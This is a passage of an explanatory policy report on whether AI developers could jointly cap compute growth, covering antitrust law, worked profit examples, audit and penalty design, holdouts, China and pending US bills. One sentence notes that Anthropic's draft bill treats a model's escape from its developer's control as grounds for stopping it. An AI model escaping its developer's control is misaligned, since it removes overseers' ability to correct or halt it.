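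Felstead suggests that developers share machines for safety research and run safety tests together, which could save them some money with less legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says an existing law on cooperative research offers partial protection. The law firm thinks a court would view companies that invest jointly in safety but set their own development schedules more favorably than companies that agree to slow down.

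### Why saving money is a weaker defence than safety

Developers that limit compute for safety can at least make an antitrust argument for doing so. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He thinks the law protects them as restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* also reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge is more sceptical. He says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the developers should have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect.

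Developers that limited compute to save money could not call the reduction a side effect, because the savings would come from it. Suppliers could also object, since their largest customers would be agreeing to buy less from them.

Part of the labs' gain from a cap would come from customers. In the fixed-prize example, customers pay the four labs $1,600 billion with or without the cap, but the labs use half as much compute under the cap. In the growing market, racing labs collect $1,400 billion from $1,225 billion of compute, or $1.14 per dollar. If they hold spending to the level that maximises their joint profit, they collect $800 billion from $400 billion, or $2 per dollar. Customers then pay 75% more for each unit of compute behind the service, and less compute goes into it.

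Some of the spending that counts as waste in the labs' accounts therefore benefits customers through lower prices, more capacity or better models. OpenAI's fivefold price cut in July is an example of what competition can bring them. If two developers are only duplicating each other's research, customers lose little when both do less of it. But the developers would have to prove that they are duplicating research they keep secret.

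Agreements that limit quality can be illegal too. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and agreed not to go beyond what the law required. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly would also deprive customers of better products, though it would have a stronger justification if the improvements were dangerous.

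American officials have so far shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

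OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies are already working on an industry standards body. But agreeing to grow more slowly is different from discussing safety tests. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share information about cyber threats, but Mondaq warns that the statement does not necessarily cover coordination on pace or output.

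*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. This went further than Amodei's narrow waiver. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Holland & Knight read Amodei's plan as possibly extending to agreed limits on training compute, which would be closer to a growth cap than his other suggestions. Even then, an exemption written for safety might not protect companies whose main aim was to spend less.

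### What penalties a law would need

A law could replace the threat of renewed racing with a penalty that falls only on the cheater. To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain. In the four-lab example, cheating gains $90 billion a year, so with an even chance of detection the fine would have to exceed $180 billion, about three quarters of the cash Anthropic had after its listing. A regulator might do better to deduct the extra compute from the developer's next allowance, and to check often enough to catch an excess while it is small.

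### What an auditor could check

Larsen and Dean suggest that each company publish a report every two weeks on how it uses compute. The company would record the chip-hours of every job and sort the jobs into the categories in their example. The report would explain how the auditor checked the figures, list any unresolved discrepancies and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that the company had classed as not raising capabilities.

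They would start by adding these reports to the safety framework that California law requires large developers to publish. Later they would move the reports to financial disclosures or another channel with heavier penalties for false statements. Chief executives and boards would then have their own reasons to make sure the figures were right.

If companies reported accurately every two weeks, one that cheated would have little time to profit before its rivals found out. Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version of their proposal is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to evade it. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this is their own estimate, and the proposal is only weeks old.

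An error of that size might not weaken the financial case much. If audits let every lab in the four-lab example exceed its $150 billion limit by 6%, each would spend $159 billion and earn $241 billion. That is $9 billion less than under perfect enforcement, but still far more than the $100 billion it would earn by racing. The error is more worrying for safety. If it were 6% of a company's total compute, a company allowed to use 20% for capabilities R&D could actually be using 26%.

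A cap on the growth of all compute would need different figures, because the total can grow while the shares in these reports stay the same. The total should be easier to check than the shares, since other companies keep records of chip orders, cloud bills and electricity use. A developer would run less antitrust risk if it gave detailed figures to an auditor or the government instead of exchanging them with competitors.

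The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough to hold American companies to a shared limit. If the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might even be enough.

### Developers who stay outside

A limit can pay off for its members even if one developer refuses to join. If three of the four labs keep to $150 billion and the fourth spends whatever earns it the most, the fourth spends about $399 billion and earns $353 billion. The other three earn $133 billion each, more than the $100 billion they would get by racing. If two labs stay outside, those two spend about $366 billion each, and the labs inside earn only $82 billion each, less than they would get by racing.

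A voluntary agreement might never attract enough members, because each lab would earn the most by being the only one to stay out. A law could require all large domestic developers to join, but it would have to define "large." Anthropic's June framework, which the company designed for safety rules, offers one possible test. It covers companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

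Smaller companies matter more the longer a growth cap lasts. Suppose a smaller company outside the cap has a tenth of a capped developer's compute and quadruples it every year, while the cap allows the developer 58% growth a year. The smaller company catches up in about two and a half years. If it only doubles its compute each year, it needs about ten years. Capped developers might help it grow by renting it machines they could no longer use. The limit would therefore have to apply to smaller companies as they neared the leaders' size.

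### What China changes

An American law can't directly limit what Chinese developers do in China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States stopped entirely, since Chinese progress depends partly on American work. Catching up would take longer if American developers were still growing by 58% a year.

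The group argues that the United States could speed up again if China came close, but some limits are easier to reverse than others. A developer with a cap on capabilities R&D could move machines from serving customers back to research. Ordering fewer machines saves the most money but is the slowest limit to reverse, because the developer might have to wait 12 to 18 months for more.

The group thinks an agreement that included China could last for years or even decades. It would also be harder to check, because a government can tamper with equipment or keep data centres outside the agreement in ways that a company could not. The group therefore wants verification built into hardware, and early measures to stop unmonitored compute from building up.

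Export controls could give American developers under a cap more time. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Lawmakers from both parties also pushed to put tighter chip controls in the defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. But these controls may make an agreement less likely if Beijing sees American calls for restraint as another way to hold China back.

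### Where the two governments stand

The Chinese newspaper Global Times has already called Amodei's September appeal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The AI Futures Project hopes that China might follow an American limit because it also wants AI to develop safely, but these responses give little sign of that.

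On 29 September, Trump unveiled a voluntary accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method.

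None of those promises limits compute. But the accord includes all five frontier developers, and it commits them to meet regularly to set standards, which they might one day ask Congress to turn into law. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, although both companies supply much of the developers' compute.

The Congress that begins in January 2027 may go further. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lawmakers will have to reintroduce any bill the old Congress has not passed.

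The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the bill to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed. Those audits could provide some of the information needed for a limit on capabilities R&D, but the bill would not impose one.

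Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably cause a disaster soon, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. According to Baker Botts, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A developer's financial trouble would not be grounds for stopping its model.

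Other proposals are more drastic. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter and bar them from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her proposal is still only a framework.

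As described, none of these proposals sets a yearly limit on compute growth. Voters may restrict compute sooner. In November, they passed more than 40 ballot measures against data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. But local restrictions also affect companies outside the AI race, and developers can try to build elsewhere.

Any federal limit would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans want stricter rules. In September, Senator Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).
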